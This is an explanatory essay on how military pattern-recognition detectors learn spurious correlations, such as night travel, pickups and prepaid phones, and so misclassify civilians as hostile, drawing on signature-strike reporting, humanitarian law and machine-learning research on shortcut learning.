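# Spurious correlations in military pattern recognition: why detectors mistake civilian activity for hostile activity

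## What a target detector learns from, and who counts as a civilian

Military pattern recognition software sorts sensor data, such as photographs, radar returns, vehicle tracks and phone logs, into categories such as tank or truck, fighter or farmer, and hostile or not hostile. Armed forces use it because drones, satellites and intercepts produce more material than analysts can look through. In most current systems, engineers supply examples that people have already labeled, and a training procedure searches for features that predict the labels, so engineers don't write the sorting rules themselves.

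A feature can predict whether an image is labeled hostile or civilian without being related to the reason for the label. If most of the hostile vehicles in a set of training images are pickup trucks driving at night, a program can do well on those images by flagging pickups at night. It would then also flag the many civilians who drive pickups at night. It is hard to establish how often real military systems make this mistake, because armed forces publish little about them. The mechanism is easier to describe, and it starts with how the program gets its categories.

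### From examples to a score

A detector, or classifier, is a program that assigns an image, a track or a person to a category. To build one by supervised learning, the builders collect examples and label each with the category the detector should output. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey, writes the training set as n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, such as an aerial photograph, and yᵢ is its label, such as "tank". The detector uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn each input into a score for every category. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the label, and training means adjusting the parameters repeatedly to reduce the average loss across the training set. Because the loss depends only on the scores and labels, a detector that identifies a tank from its gun barrel has the same loss as one that identifies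 it from the sky, if both produce the same scores.

Before training, the builders usually set aside some of the labelled examples as a test set. If the detector does well on these, it has done more than memorise the training photographs. But a good result shows only that the detector can handle new examples from the same cameras, places and days.

Whoever uses a detector has to choose a threshold, which is the lowest score they will act on. A lower threshold catches more of the hostile vehicles but also flags more of the civilian ones. The score is easy to misread, because 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of being hostile only if someone has checked that about eight in ten cases with that score were hostile. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars, describes an invented attack, with technical notes, and shows how a threshold can affect one person. The attacking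 army's software scores every resident of a town from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of belonging to the enemy force, and it classifies everyone at seven or above as a member. A man named Christo scores seven and is classified as a member, but with a six, on very nearly the same evidence, he would have remained classified as a resident.

The same story contains a very different kind of detector. A drone's software recognises a truck arriving at a disused community centre, then two more, then people loading what look like crates. The label "truck" describes an object, and anyone with the image can check it. An analyst in the story makes a claim about the trucks' status, concluding from the place, the timing and the crates that they belong to the enemy and carry weapons.

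A builder could try to train a detector to also judge whether a truck is hostile, with "hostile truck" as a label. A second annotator can correct a wrong "truck" label by looking at the photograph, but can't tell from it whether the truck is hostile, because that depends on facts outside the picture. The "hostile" label has to come from an intelligence report, an informant or the record of an earlier strike, and if that source was wrong, the detector learns the error.

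### The tank that was a cloudy day

Teachers of machine learning often tell a story about what can go wrong. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network (a learning program loosely modelled on nerve cells) to find tanks half hidden among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs of woods with tanks and 100 of woods without, trained the network on half of each, and found that it sorted the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried it on new photographs, and it did no better than chance. Eventually somebody noticed that all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather rather than detect tanks.

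Two things are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. One causes the other when changing the first changes the second. In the story, tanks and clouds are perfectly correlated, but changing the weather would not make a tank appear. The day of the photo session determined both whether a photo showed tanks and whether the sky was cloudy. Ye and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it is a coincidence or is caused by an outside variable like this. For a detector, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not come from what makes the label true. A decision rule that relies on such a link is called a shortcut.

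The survey's notation also makes clear why the test set did not reveal the problem. Sorting the photographs by label and by the suspect feature gives four groups: tank under cloud, tank under sun, empty woods under cloud, and empty woods under sun. The researchers had 100 pictures in the first group, 100 in the last and none in the other two. The rule "cloudy means tank" is right on all 200 pictures, as is the rule the researchers wanted, so accuracy on these pictures cannot distinguish the two. On a new set with equal numbers in all four groups, the weather rule would be right only half the time. This kind of difference between the training data and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift, and a detector that depends on a shortcut can work well until one occurs.

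The story is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of tellings, traces none of them to a report, a laboratory or a named researcher who saw it happen. The details also vary. The tanks are American in one version, Soviet in another and plywood in a third, and they are photographed on a sunny day in some versions and a cloudy day in others. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, the difference comes from how a laboratory developed two rolls of film, not from the weather. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart already called the story a "legend" when they published it in 1992, in a passage that *Detecting Tanks* reproduces.

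The tank story does seem to have some basis in a real event. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier about a network that could pick out tanks in photographs. He stood up afterwards and said that the picture with the tank had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so perhaps the network was only telling bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The essay suggests that the talk was about the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. That link is a conjecture, though a good one. Kanal recalled no failure, and said the method worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports. An earlier report from the project also describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness,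 which would have made it hard for the network to use this shortcut.

The essay also argues that the tale exaggerates the danger. Builders of modern image detectors routinely standardise brightness and train on artificially lightened and darkened copies, and they often start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million or more varied photographs. A detector that relied only on average brightness would be a surprise today. These methods address that one shortcut, but the essay records another that got through. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph insects of 54 classes in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, an image that marks which regions drive the output, showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than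 the insects. Similarly, Ye and colleagues report that networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital. Nobody running either project had thought to control for the bubbles or tokens.

### Why nobody can photograph hostility

Unlike the label "tank", the label "hostile" often can't be checked against the image, and the law of armed conflict shows why. Its main written rules on who and what a force may attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

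Under Article 43, members of a party's armed forces, other than medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants, and the other side may attack them. The armed forces include every organised group or unit under a command responsible to that party. Membership therefore depends on a person's relation to a chain of command, and a uniform is only evidence of it. Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians only during an attack or an operation preparing for one. In situations that make this impossible, a fighter keeps combatant status by carrying arms openly during the engagement and while visible to the enemy in the deployment before it.

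People outside the armed forces are, broadly, civilians (Article 50). Under Article 51, they are protected "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. On this wording, a villager who helps to fire a mortar on Monday and mends a roof on Tuesday is protected again on Tuesday, provided he has not joined the force he helped. His face, clothes and phone are the same on both days. Conversely, under Article 41, a soldier in full uniform who clearly surrenders or lies unconscious is no longer a lawful target.

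Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its "nature, location, purpose or use" contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A camera can often settle nature, since a tank is military whatever it is doing. Whether location counts depends on the campaign, as with a bridge that one side needs in order to advance. Purpose means intended future use. Present use can change within hours without changing an object's appearance, as when a civilian truck takes on military cargo under a tarpaulin. A military object can also become civilian without the targeting file being updated. When an American missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in 2026 and killed almost 170 people, an initial examination found that Iran's military had once occupied the building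 but no longer did, according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*. The US government had intelligence about the conversion, but it never reached the people who planned the strike.

A program that has to classify someone as a civilian or a fighter relies on indirect signs. Bruun and Bo, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in August 2025 that where fighters wear no uniform, the builders of a targeting system have to assemble a profile from assumptions about how hostile people behave, and that civilians may behave the same way. They see the same problem with objects that are military only because of their context. A system that looks for temporary command centres may mistake a religious gathering for one if its training data contained too few such gatherings.

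### What the law does with doubt

When there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets up a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. In its 2003 Galić judgment, which the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal read the rule on objects to mean that an attacker must hold fire when it is not reasonable to believe that the object is in military use.

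The United States has not ratified the treaty, mainly because of a provision on non-state fighters, as the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* explains. States outside the treaty are still bound by customary law, which, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), contains parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities for wars between states and for civil wars. The US position on whether custom also includes the presumption of civilian status has changed. In the 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual, which Lawfare quotes, the US Defense Department denied that customary law contained any such presumption. It feared, in a passage cited by the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, that fighters would exploit one by mixing with civilians, putting those civilians in more danger. Since the 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and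 objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The Pentagon described this as a legal duty when it announced the change, and a second commentary from the Lieber Institute calls the rule analogous to the Protocol's.

None of these texts quantifies doubt, which makes them awkward to build into a detector. A detector with two categories and a threshold must classify every case, including Christo's, as either civilian or hostile, even when the evidence is unclear. The law also requires attackers to err towards "civilian", whereas a standard loss function by default penalizes scoring a civilian as hostile and scoring a fighter as civilian equally. Builders can deliberately weight the two errors differently, or add a third category for cases that a person must look into, but either way they have to settle on a number that the lawyers never supplied.

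### Who acts on the answer

The same detector may be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, and the consequences of a false alarm depend on which. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, and people decide whether to attack them. An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a further human decision. Bruun and Bo conclude that a misidentification does direct harm in an autonomous weapon, but in a decision-support system it does harm only if the users act on it.

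The value of human review depends on what the reviewer has time to do. In the fictional Airwars scenario, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind Christo's rating of seven, cannot read the original posts, skips the last items and confirms the rating. The scenario isn't evidence about any real headquarters, but it shows how a system can formally count as decision support even when the human barely checks its output.

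The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is also in dispute. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and American doctrine is changing. Bloomberg News reviewed a revision of the US military's targeting principles, approved in April 2026 without public notice. According to its report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document says that humans currently initiate actions and envisions later systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. By that account, all of it is still decision support, and a civilian wrongly flagged by a detector is harmed only after a person accepts the flag.

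## Indicators that fighters and civilians share

Intelligence analysts used video and intercepts to judge who was hostile well before anyone proposed leaving that judgment to software. They relied on indicators, observable features that they took as signs that someone was hostile. The best-documented examples come from the American drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, where the attackers often didn't know the names of the people they were killing.

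### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, attackers target someone because he shows a "signature", a pattern of behaviour or a characteristic that they associate with terrorist activity. Personality strikes instead target a known individual, such as the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller drew this distinction in a lecture reported by UCLA and said that signature strikes made up the overwhelming majority of American drone attacks.

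The figures behind that claim are less firm than the claim suggests. In a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), Heller cites a Reuters report on the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010. Only 8 per cent, or about 40 people, were senior or mid-level figures whose identities the attackers could have known. But this figure counts people rather than strikes, and a missile aimed at a known commander may also kill unknown men travelling with him. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen as Drone Targets?* more cautiously says that attacks on unknown militants "reportedly may account for the majority".

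The Obama administration never spoke publicly about these strikes, so ProPublica compiled a list of signatures from what officials, mostly anonymous, had said by January 2013. Some of the signatures are hard to explain innocently, such as assembling a car bomb, possessing explosives or operating a training camp. Others concern whom people associated with or how they travelled, such as "consorting with known militants", travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, or driving in a convoy that looked like one carrying fleeing Taliban leaders.

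Several indicators describe little more than appearance. One intelligence official mentioned large groups of armed men. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, mentioned armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading towards the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said that "the definition is a male between the ages of 20 and 40". A senior official passed on a joke that the CIA would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist training camp.

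These remarks don't establish what the targeting rules were. Munter's remark sounds more like a complaint than a criterion, and the list doesn't show how many signs an analyst needed before recommending an attack. Officials defended the intelligence as thorough, saying it drew on "days" of drone surveillance and on other sources. One said in 2010 that the targets' actions over time had made the threat obvious. For Yemen, officials described stricter tests, such as a plot against Americans or a truck configured to attack the US embassy in Sanaa, but experts thought some strikes there had targeted local militants.

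### Which signatures could justify an attack

Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, found that some signature strikes clearly respect the duty under international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) to distinguish fighters from civilians. Others violate that duty as a matter of law, regardless of what the attackers later learn. The rest would need evidence about the target that the United States was unlikely to have before it fired.

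Human rights law, which forbids arbitrary killing, is stricter than humanitarian law. Heller concluded that it would rule out most, though not all, of the signature strikes that humanitarian law permits. He wrote on Opinio Juris that strikes violating both bodies of law might amount to crimes against humanity.

The answer varies because signatures differ in how directly they bear on what the law asks. In a conflict between a state and an armed group, as SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* explains, combatant status does not technically exist. Attackers have to go by what people do: whether they take a direct part in hostilities or perform functions that indicate membership of the armed group. (SIPRI is the Stockholm institute where Bruun and Bo work.)

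On that test, assembling a car bomb for the group already counts, but being a man of 30 doesn't, however long he is watched. Armed men driving towards a border are harder to judge. They may be lawful targets if an armed group has sent them to fight, but a drone's video shows only the rifles and the road, so the attackers would need to learn who sent them from another source.

### From signatures to software

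It is less clear whether software helped to choose any of these targets. In *Killer algorithms*, a 2018 opinion piece in The Jordan Times, the American lawyer Cori Crider concludes that two men killed in a drone attack in Yemen "got mistakenly caught up in a semi-automated targeting matrix". One was a village policeman and the other an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda days earlier. Crider, who interviewed survivors of the attack, cites the United States' admission that it attacks unidentified people and its reliance on huge sweeps of signals data in Yemen, where it has few informants. This makes her account possible, but White House officials never told the men's relatives why the attack had happened, and the software's role is her inference.

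SIPRI researchers Blanchard and Bruun (2024) consider how indicators of this kind could get into a targeting system. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* describes proxy indicators, which are indirect measures of something that may be impossible to measure directly. A postcode, for example, can serve as a proxy for income. Using age, gender or race as a proxy for combatant status is a problem. Leaving those characteristics out of the data may not help, because a learning system can find patterns that its developers are unlikely to notice. It could still estimate a man's age from his work, his travel or the people he calls.

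SIPRI's 2025 report describes a targeting system trained on data in which enemy behaviour includes groups of young men carrying weapons. Such a system could classify men who are hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, as lawful targets. If the training data includes little information on how people with sensory or psychosocial impairments behave, a system may also interpret their shouting or failure to respond as hostile.

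The SIPRI report defines bias as an unintended inclination for or against certain people that is systemic and unfair, usually along demographic lines. This definition covers only some of the errors that matter here. A detector that flags every pickup truck has learned a bad rule, but it is biased in SIPRI's sense only if its errors unfairly affect some group, such as poor farmers.

SIPRI's evidence is expert opinion. The researchers reviewed the literature, held five interviews and ran a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025, where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. According to SIPRI, the participants included people from the International Committee of the Red Cross, governments, OpenAI and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces. The researchers had no targeting system to test and measured no error rates, so their examples show how a civilian could match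 a profile, but not how often it happens.

### Vehicles and convoys

An armed group without armoured vehicles usually drives whatever it can get locally, which in many rural areas is a pickup truck. A pickup can carry men or a heavy weapon over bad tracks, and local mechanics know how to repair it. A farmer buys the same truck to carry crops, for much the same reasons. The roads and the local market are a common cause of both choices, so the type of vehicle alone is weak evidence of whether the driver is a fighter. Fighters also gain by driving what everyone else drives, because it makes them harder to find.

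A modification to a particular vehicle can be much stronger evidence than "armed men in a pickup". One example officials gave for Yemen was a truck configured to attack the embassy in Sanaa, and few farmers or traders have a reason to prepare a truck that way.

Fighters drive in convoy to arrive in strength and to protect each other. Traders and relief agencies may do it because the road is dangerous or because a vehicle travelling alone could break down and be stranded. Here too, an insecure road can be a common cause, since it gives everyone a reason to travel together. Wedding parties drive in convoy because the guests are all going to the same place.

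On 12 December 2013 an American drone attacked a wedding procession near Radda, in Yemen, that was taking a bride to the groom's village. The convoy had stopped because of a flat tyre. The drone fired four missiles at a Toyota Hilux, a common pickup, whose three occupants got out before the missiles landed. The strike killed 12 men and injured 15 other people, all from the two families, and none of the dead were on local authorities' lists of al-Qaeda members. The convoy's appearance may not have caused the attack, because the attackers may have had other information. But it was a line of vehicles, including at least one pickup, halted on a rural road in an area where al-Qaeda was active, so images of it would have contained little that a detector trained on militant convoys could use to tell it apart from them.

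Carrying a rifle doesn't prove that someone is a fighter either. SIPRI notes that people in some communities can routinely move in armed groups for hunting or for ceremonial and religious festivities. Blair's signature also includes travel toward the Afghan border, which makes it more specific, but it would still fit armed villagers who live on the road to the border.

### Activity at night

Night activity is the least documented of these indicators. None of the signatures that ProPublica collected includes the time of day, and neither do SIPRI's examples. Someone might still propose it because darkness hides fighters from anyone without night-vision equipment, and people planting a roadside bomb have reason to do it when the road is empty.

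Civilians are out at night for many ordinary reasons. A farmer who shares an irrigation channel may have to open his gate at two in the morning if that is when his turn comes. Traders drive overnight to reach a market by dawn, and families take a child to hospital when a fever rises. During Ramadan, people who have fasted all day eat, shop and visit relatives after sunset. In hot countries, people do some of this at night because of the heat, whether or not there is a war.

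War can also give civilians and fighters the same reason to behave alike. If aircraft attack vehicles on a road by day, a bus driver may travel at night to avoid them, as a fighter would. Because the same danger causes both journeys, night travel becomes weaker evidence of hostile activity. A curfew that people obey has the opposite effect, because it keeps most civilians indoors and makes a moving vehicle stronger evidence of hostile activity.

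The value of this indicator can change from month to month. SIPRI warns of "data drift", a shift in the data's distribution that builds up during a conflict, and gives a change in civilian mobility as an example. A detector trained on quiet nights before Ramadan could be used on busy nights during it, even if the fighters' behavior hasn't changed.

### Location

Fighters gather near military bases to watch or attack them, near roads to move supplies or lay ambushes, and near power plants to sabotage or defend them. Most of the other people near these places live or work there. Bases employ cleaners and drivers, power plants have night shifts, and shops open along roads to reach customers. Both groups are there because the road or plant is useful to them, so being near one is weak evidence of which group a person belongs to.

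American officials nonetheless gave location a lot of weight. Heller's post *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration's method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proves them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic about the people found in such an area.

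Heller presents the method as a definition of "combatant" for signature strikes, but the newspaper was describing how officials counted the dead. That doesn't show that they would have attacked any man in the area. But if someone later used the strike records as training data, the dead men would be labeled "combatant" by default, and a detector would learn from them that men of a certain age in a certain place are fighters.

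Blanchard and Bruun point out that a dataset may accurately record where forces have targeted terrorist cells and still be skewed, if those forces watched some places far more than others. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 men, of whom 100 are fighters. Drones watch the first district four times as much as the second, and analysts identify 40 fighters in the first and 10 in the second. The builders of a detector then add equal numbers of civilians from each. In their data, the first district supplies 80 per cent of the hostile examples and 50 per cent of the civilian ones, so living there looks like a sign of being a fighter, even though fighters make up 1 per cent of the men in both districts. The builders could remove this false signal by taking civilians from the two districts in the same four-to-one ratio, but only if they knew about the uneven surveillance.

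Identifying buildings also involves assumptions about culture. The experts at SIPRI's workshop considered two hypothetical loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. One searched for weapons stores and the other for temporary command centres. Both relied on features such as layout, architectural style and building materials, which vary from region to region. The experts thought the second was more dangerous because it has to infer a building's use partly from people's movements around it.

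Commanders and worshippers both arrive at a building, stay for a while and leave in groups. These movements needn't have a common cause, since commanders come to plan and worshippers to pray, but they can leave similar tracks, which explains the confusion that Bruun and Bo warned of. Blanchard and Bruun describe a related failure in software meant to find protected buildings. If its examples of churches are all in Western styles, it may miss churches that look different.

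A person who visits a suspicious address may be a fighter or a civilian. After a drone strike in Kabul in 2021, US officials said that the car they hit had been to an Islamic State safe house. Three weeks later, they admitted that it had been carrying aid workers.

### Phone habits

SIPRI's best-known example is the prepaid phone card. A fighter may prefer one because it needs no long contract and, where sellers don't check identities, is harder to trace. The 2025 report notes that prepaid phones may also be common among civilians in some communities, and Bruun and Bo give migrant workers as an example. A worker who expects to leave in six months, or who has no local bank account, has good reason to buy a prepaid card because it is cheap and flexible.

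Fighters may pass phones around so that nobody can tie a number to one man, and a poor family may share a phone because it can't afford several. Either way, the phone's record of calls and movements covers everyone who uses it. If three brothers share a phone and one of them repairs a militant's motorcycle, the militant's number will appear in the phone's record whichever brother is carrying it.

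As an indicator, contact with militants has the same weakness, even when everyone has their own phone. Global-e's *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* gives communication with known terrorists as one pattern that could lead observers to think someone belongs to a terrorist organisation. Recruits and couriers talk to known members, but so do the members' mothers, creditors and doctors. A village policeman or an imam who argues against al-Qaeda, like the two men in Crider's article, might well have to speak to its members to oppose them. Crider doesn't say whether either man had done so.

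Having no phone can put a civilian at risk in a different way. SIPRI describes systems that treat phone activity as a sign that civilians are present. In an area where few people have phones, such a system could miss families who are at home, and an attacker would then underestimate how many civilians a strike might kill.

### Why armed forces use indicators anyway

An army that ignored all indirect indicators could identify fighters without uniforms only once they were shooting or laying a bomb, when it might be too late to protect anyone. Indicators do sometimes lead to the right people. In Heller's post on his article, an American official claims that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. Even if that is true, the claim leaves out how many civilians died for each wanted man killed and how many strikes of each kind there were.

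The experts whom SIPRI cites disagree about how much discretion the law gives armed forces in designing target profiles. Some think that very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person or object individually and in context. Others say that the discretion is broad. SIPRI accepts that there is discretion but says that it doesn't cover unreasonable criteria that produce foreseeable and systematic errors. An army that uses prepaid phones as an indicator in a city full of migrant workers would have trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the errors.

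Defenders of indicators can also reply that nobody proposes to attack a man on the basis of one indicator. SIPRI describes prepaid phones and armed groups as possible proxies for combat status only "together with other elements". Several weak signs can be informative in combination, much as a doctor may diagnose from a fever, a rash and a recent journey when none of them would be enough alone. But each sign has to add information that the others don't. A farmer in a border village may drive a pickup, own a rifle, use a prepaid phone and have a cousin in the local militia, and all four may be true simply because he lives there. An analyst or a program that treats them as four independent pieces of evidence will greatly overestimate the probability that he is a fighter.

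## Why training favours shared indicators, and how they produce false alarms

An analyst who watches a border village for a year may learn that half its farmers own rifles and drive pickups. A detector has only the labelled examples its builders collected. If those examples understate how common a sign is among civilians, the detector will treat that sign as stronger evidence of hostility than it is.

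### A causal graph of night driving

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. A graph for night driving needs four boxes, labelled "conflict", "civilian life", "hostile status" and "night movement". One arrow runs from conflict to hostile status, because war brings people into armed groups. Another runs from conflict to night movement, because drivers of every kind wait for darkness when aircraft attack the roads by day. A third runs from civilian life to night movement, because irrigation turns, early markets and Ramadan evenings put people on the road whether or not there is a war.

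Night movement can be correlated with hostile status without causing it. Suppose two provinces have 1,000 vehicles each. In the quiet one, 1 per cent of the vehicles are hostile and 10 per cent move at night. In the heavily bombed one, 10 per cent are hostile and 50 per cent move at night. Within each province, fighters and civilians are equally likely to drive at night, so the hour doesn't help distinguish them. But if someone pools the records, 8.5 per cent of the night vehicles are hostile and only 4.2 per cent of the day vehicles, because most of the night traffic comes from the bombed province. A detector trained on the pooled records would learn to treat vehicles moving at night as about twice as likely to be hostile.

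*The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) illustrates the same structure with the moon. The moon's phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so each predicts the other, but changing the tide would not change the brightness.

The graph for night driving is still too simple, because fighters also drive at night to hide. It needs an arrow from hostile status to night driving, which makes night driving a symptom of being a fighter. A machine gun mounted on a truck is also a symptom, since the gun doesn't make the driver hostile. The gun is a better indicator because it has few other causes, while night driving has many, and their strength changes with the season and the course of the war.

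### Where the misleading examples come from

The way people collect examples can create a correlation that does not exist outside the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows mostly in green pastures and camels mostly in deserts. The network fails on cows on a sandy beach because it has learned to classify the landscape instead of the animal. An army could produce the same effect by filming fighters mainly on night raids and taking its civilian examples from daytime traffic surveys. Darkness would then separate the two categories very well, even though nobody intended it to.

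Combining datasets can also introduce a correlation. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to find diseases in chest X-rays from four sources. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each of two hospitals and recorded the lowest of the four results. In 43 per cent of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital's X-rays to the training data reduced that lowest accuracy, even though the test included patients from the second hospital. Disease rates differed between the sources (6.8 per cent of the images in one showed pneumonia, and 1.3 per cent in another), and the networks could recognise a hospital from traces in its images. A network could therefore lower its training error by guessing "sick" more often for the hospital where the disease was more common. In 37 of the 47 comparisons that got worse, accuracy rose for the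 patients whom such a guess gets right and fell for the rest. If an army added video from a second drone fleet that had mostly followed suspects, its detector could likewise learn to recognise that fleet's cameras and guess "hostile" more often for their video.

Some civilians may hardly appear in the data, because analysts have little reason to save and label video of a lorry making a delivery at three in the morning. If a set of 10,000 examples includes only 50 civilian vehicles at night, a detector that gets every one of them wrong loses half a percentage point of accuracy. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes this as a general hazard of features that are predictive on average, since overall accuracy may be high while accuracy for certain subgroups is unacceptably low. If the test set comes from the same archive, it will also contain too few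 night-time civilians for the failure to show in the overall score.

The labels may record suspicion rather than verified status. If an analyst marks a vehicle as hostile because it left a village at two in the morning, the causal graph needs another arrow, from night movement to the label, and the detector learns the analyst's rule. Suppose analysts have marked 1,000 night vehicles as hostile for this reason, and 600 of them were. A detector that flags all 1,000 agrees with the labels every time, and it will do equally well on a test set that the same analysts labelled. Nothing calculated from those labels can reveal the 400 errors, so somebody would have to find out independently who was in the vehicles.

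Even random labelling errors can make a shortcut harder to notice. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used satellite images of 30 kinds of object and made the region of the world correlate with the label in the training data. They corrupted labels at random and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every corrupted label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on new data, so a builder who chose the network with the highest accuracy on familiar data would have chosen one of the worst for use elsewhere. With clean labels, networks that did better on familiar data also did better on new data. The reversal also disappeared when the networks did not fit every label. Errors in intelligence labels are unlikely to be random, since they follow whatever made the analyst suspicious. The size of the effect in military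 data could therefore be quite different.

### When strikes supply the next labels

A detector that influences where forces look also influences its own future training data. The best-studied case is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) reports Kristian Lum and William Isaac's finding that PredPol, a widely used program of this kind, predicted crime hotspots in predominantly Black neighbourhoods. The arrests officers then make there become additional training data, according to the chapter.

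Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, built a mathematical model of this loop and proved that it can repeatedly send police back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate. Crime reports from residents weaken the effect because they don't depend on where officers already are, but they don't eliminate it.

In a hypothetical military case, two valleys have the same number of fighters, and in the first month drones happen to find six in one and four in the other. The commander then sends every flight to the valley with more recorded fighters, where the drones find ten a month. After two more months, the record contains 26 fighters from the first valley and four from the second. If a detector is trained on that record, 87 per cent of its hostile examples will come from the first valley, although both valleys have the same number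 of fighters.

Every label in this version is correct, but strikes can also add wrong labels. These may be harder to correct than a wrongful arrest, because the person who could have disputed the label may be dead. If the dead are counted as combatants by default, each mistaken strike at night could strengthen the link between darkness and hostility in the next training set. No public evidence establishes that any army has trained a detector on such counts, but the policing research makes this feedback loop a plausible risk wherever a force reuses its own strike records.

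### Why average error rewards the shortcut

Training reduces the average loss, which has no separate term for a suspect feature such as darkness. If using darkness brings the scores closer to the labels, the average loss falls by the same amount whether darkness correlates with the labels because of the fighters' tactics or because of the camera crew's schedule. Arjovsky and colleagues write that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

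This explains why a detector would use darkness as well as the gun, but not why it might use darkness *instead* of the gun. To explain that, researchers point to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to settle on simple rules when more complicated ones are also available. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the current loss. Darkness shows in nearly every pixel, so a small change to the parameters can exploit it. To use a gun barrel, the network has to learn to detect edges, then a thin shape, then that shape above a truck bed.

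Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two categories using that feature alone. Fewer pieces mean a simpler feature. They built artificial datasets in which every feature predicted the label perfectly but some were simpler than others. The networks relied only on the simplest feature. Scrambling it reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 complex features and one simple one.

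The researchers also made images by stacking a handwritten digit and a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to read the digit and ignored the vehicle, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features would make them more accurate. In another dataset designed by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature was right 95 per cent of the time and each complex feature was always right. The networks used the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent. When it was removed, networks of the same design learned the complex features and reached 100 per cent. Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to separate simple features cleanly from complex ones, and they only conjecture that the same happens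 widely in natural data.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a small network. In their problem, the correct label depends on whether two inputs match, as when a guard compares a truck's markings with its papers. Neither input is useful alone. A third input serves as a shortcut, because it agrees with the label in almost every example and requires no comparison. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most training examples correctly by a wide margin, so they contribute little to the loss and training does less to teach the matching rule. The network ends up right on almost every example where the shortcut works and wrong on almost every example where it fails. Without the shortcut, the same number of examples would have been enough for it to learn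 the matching rule.

The proof covers only an extreme case, in which exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When exceptions made up a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the genuine rule but also keeps the shortcut. This suggests that, in a military dataset, it matters a great deal whether civilians driving at night are almost absent or a steady minority.

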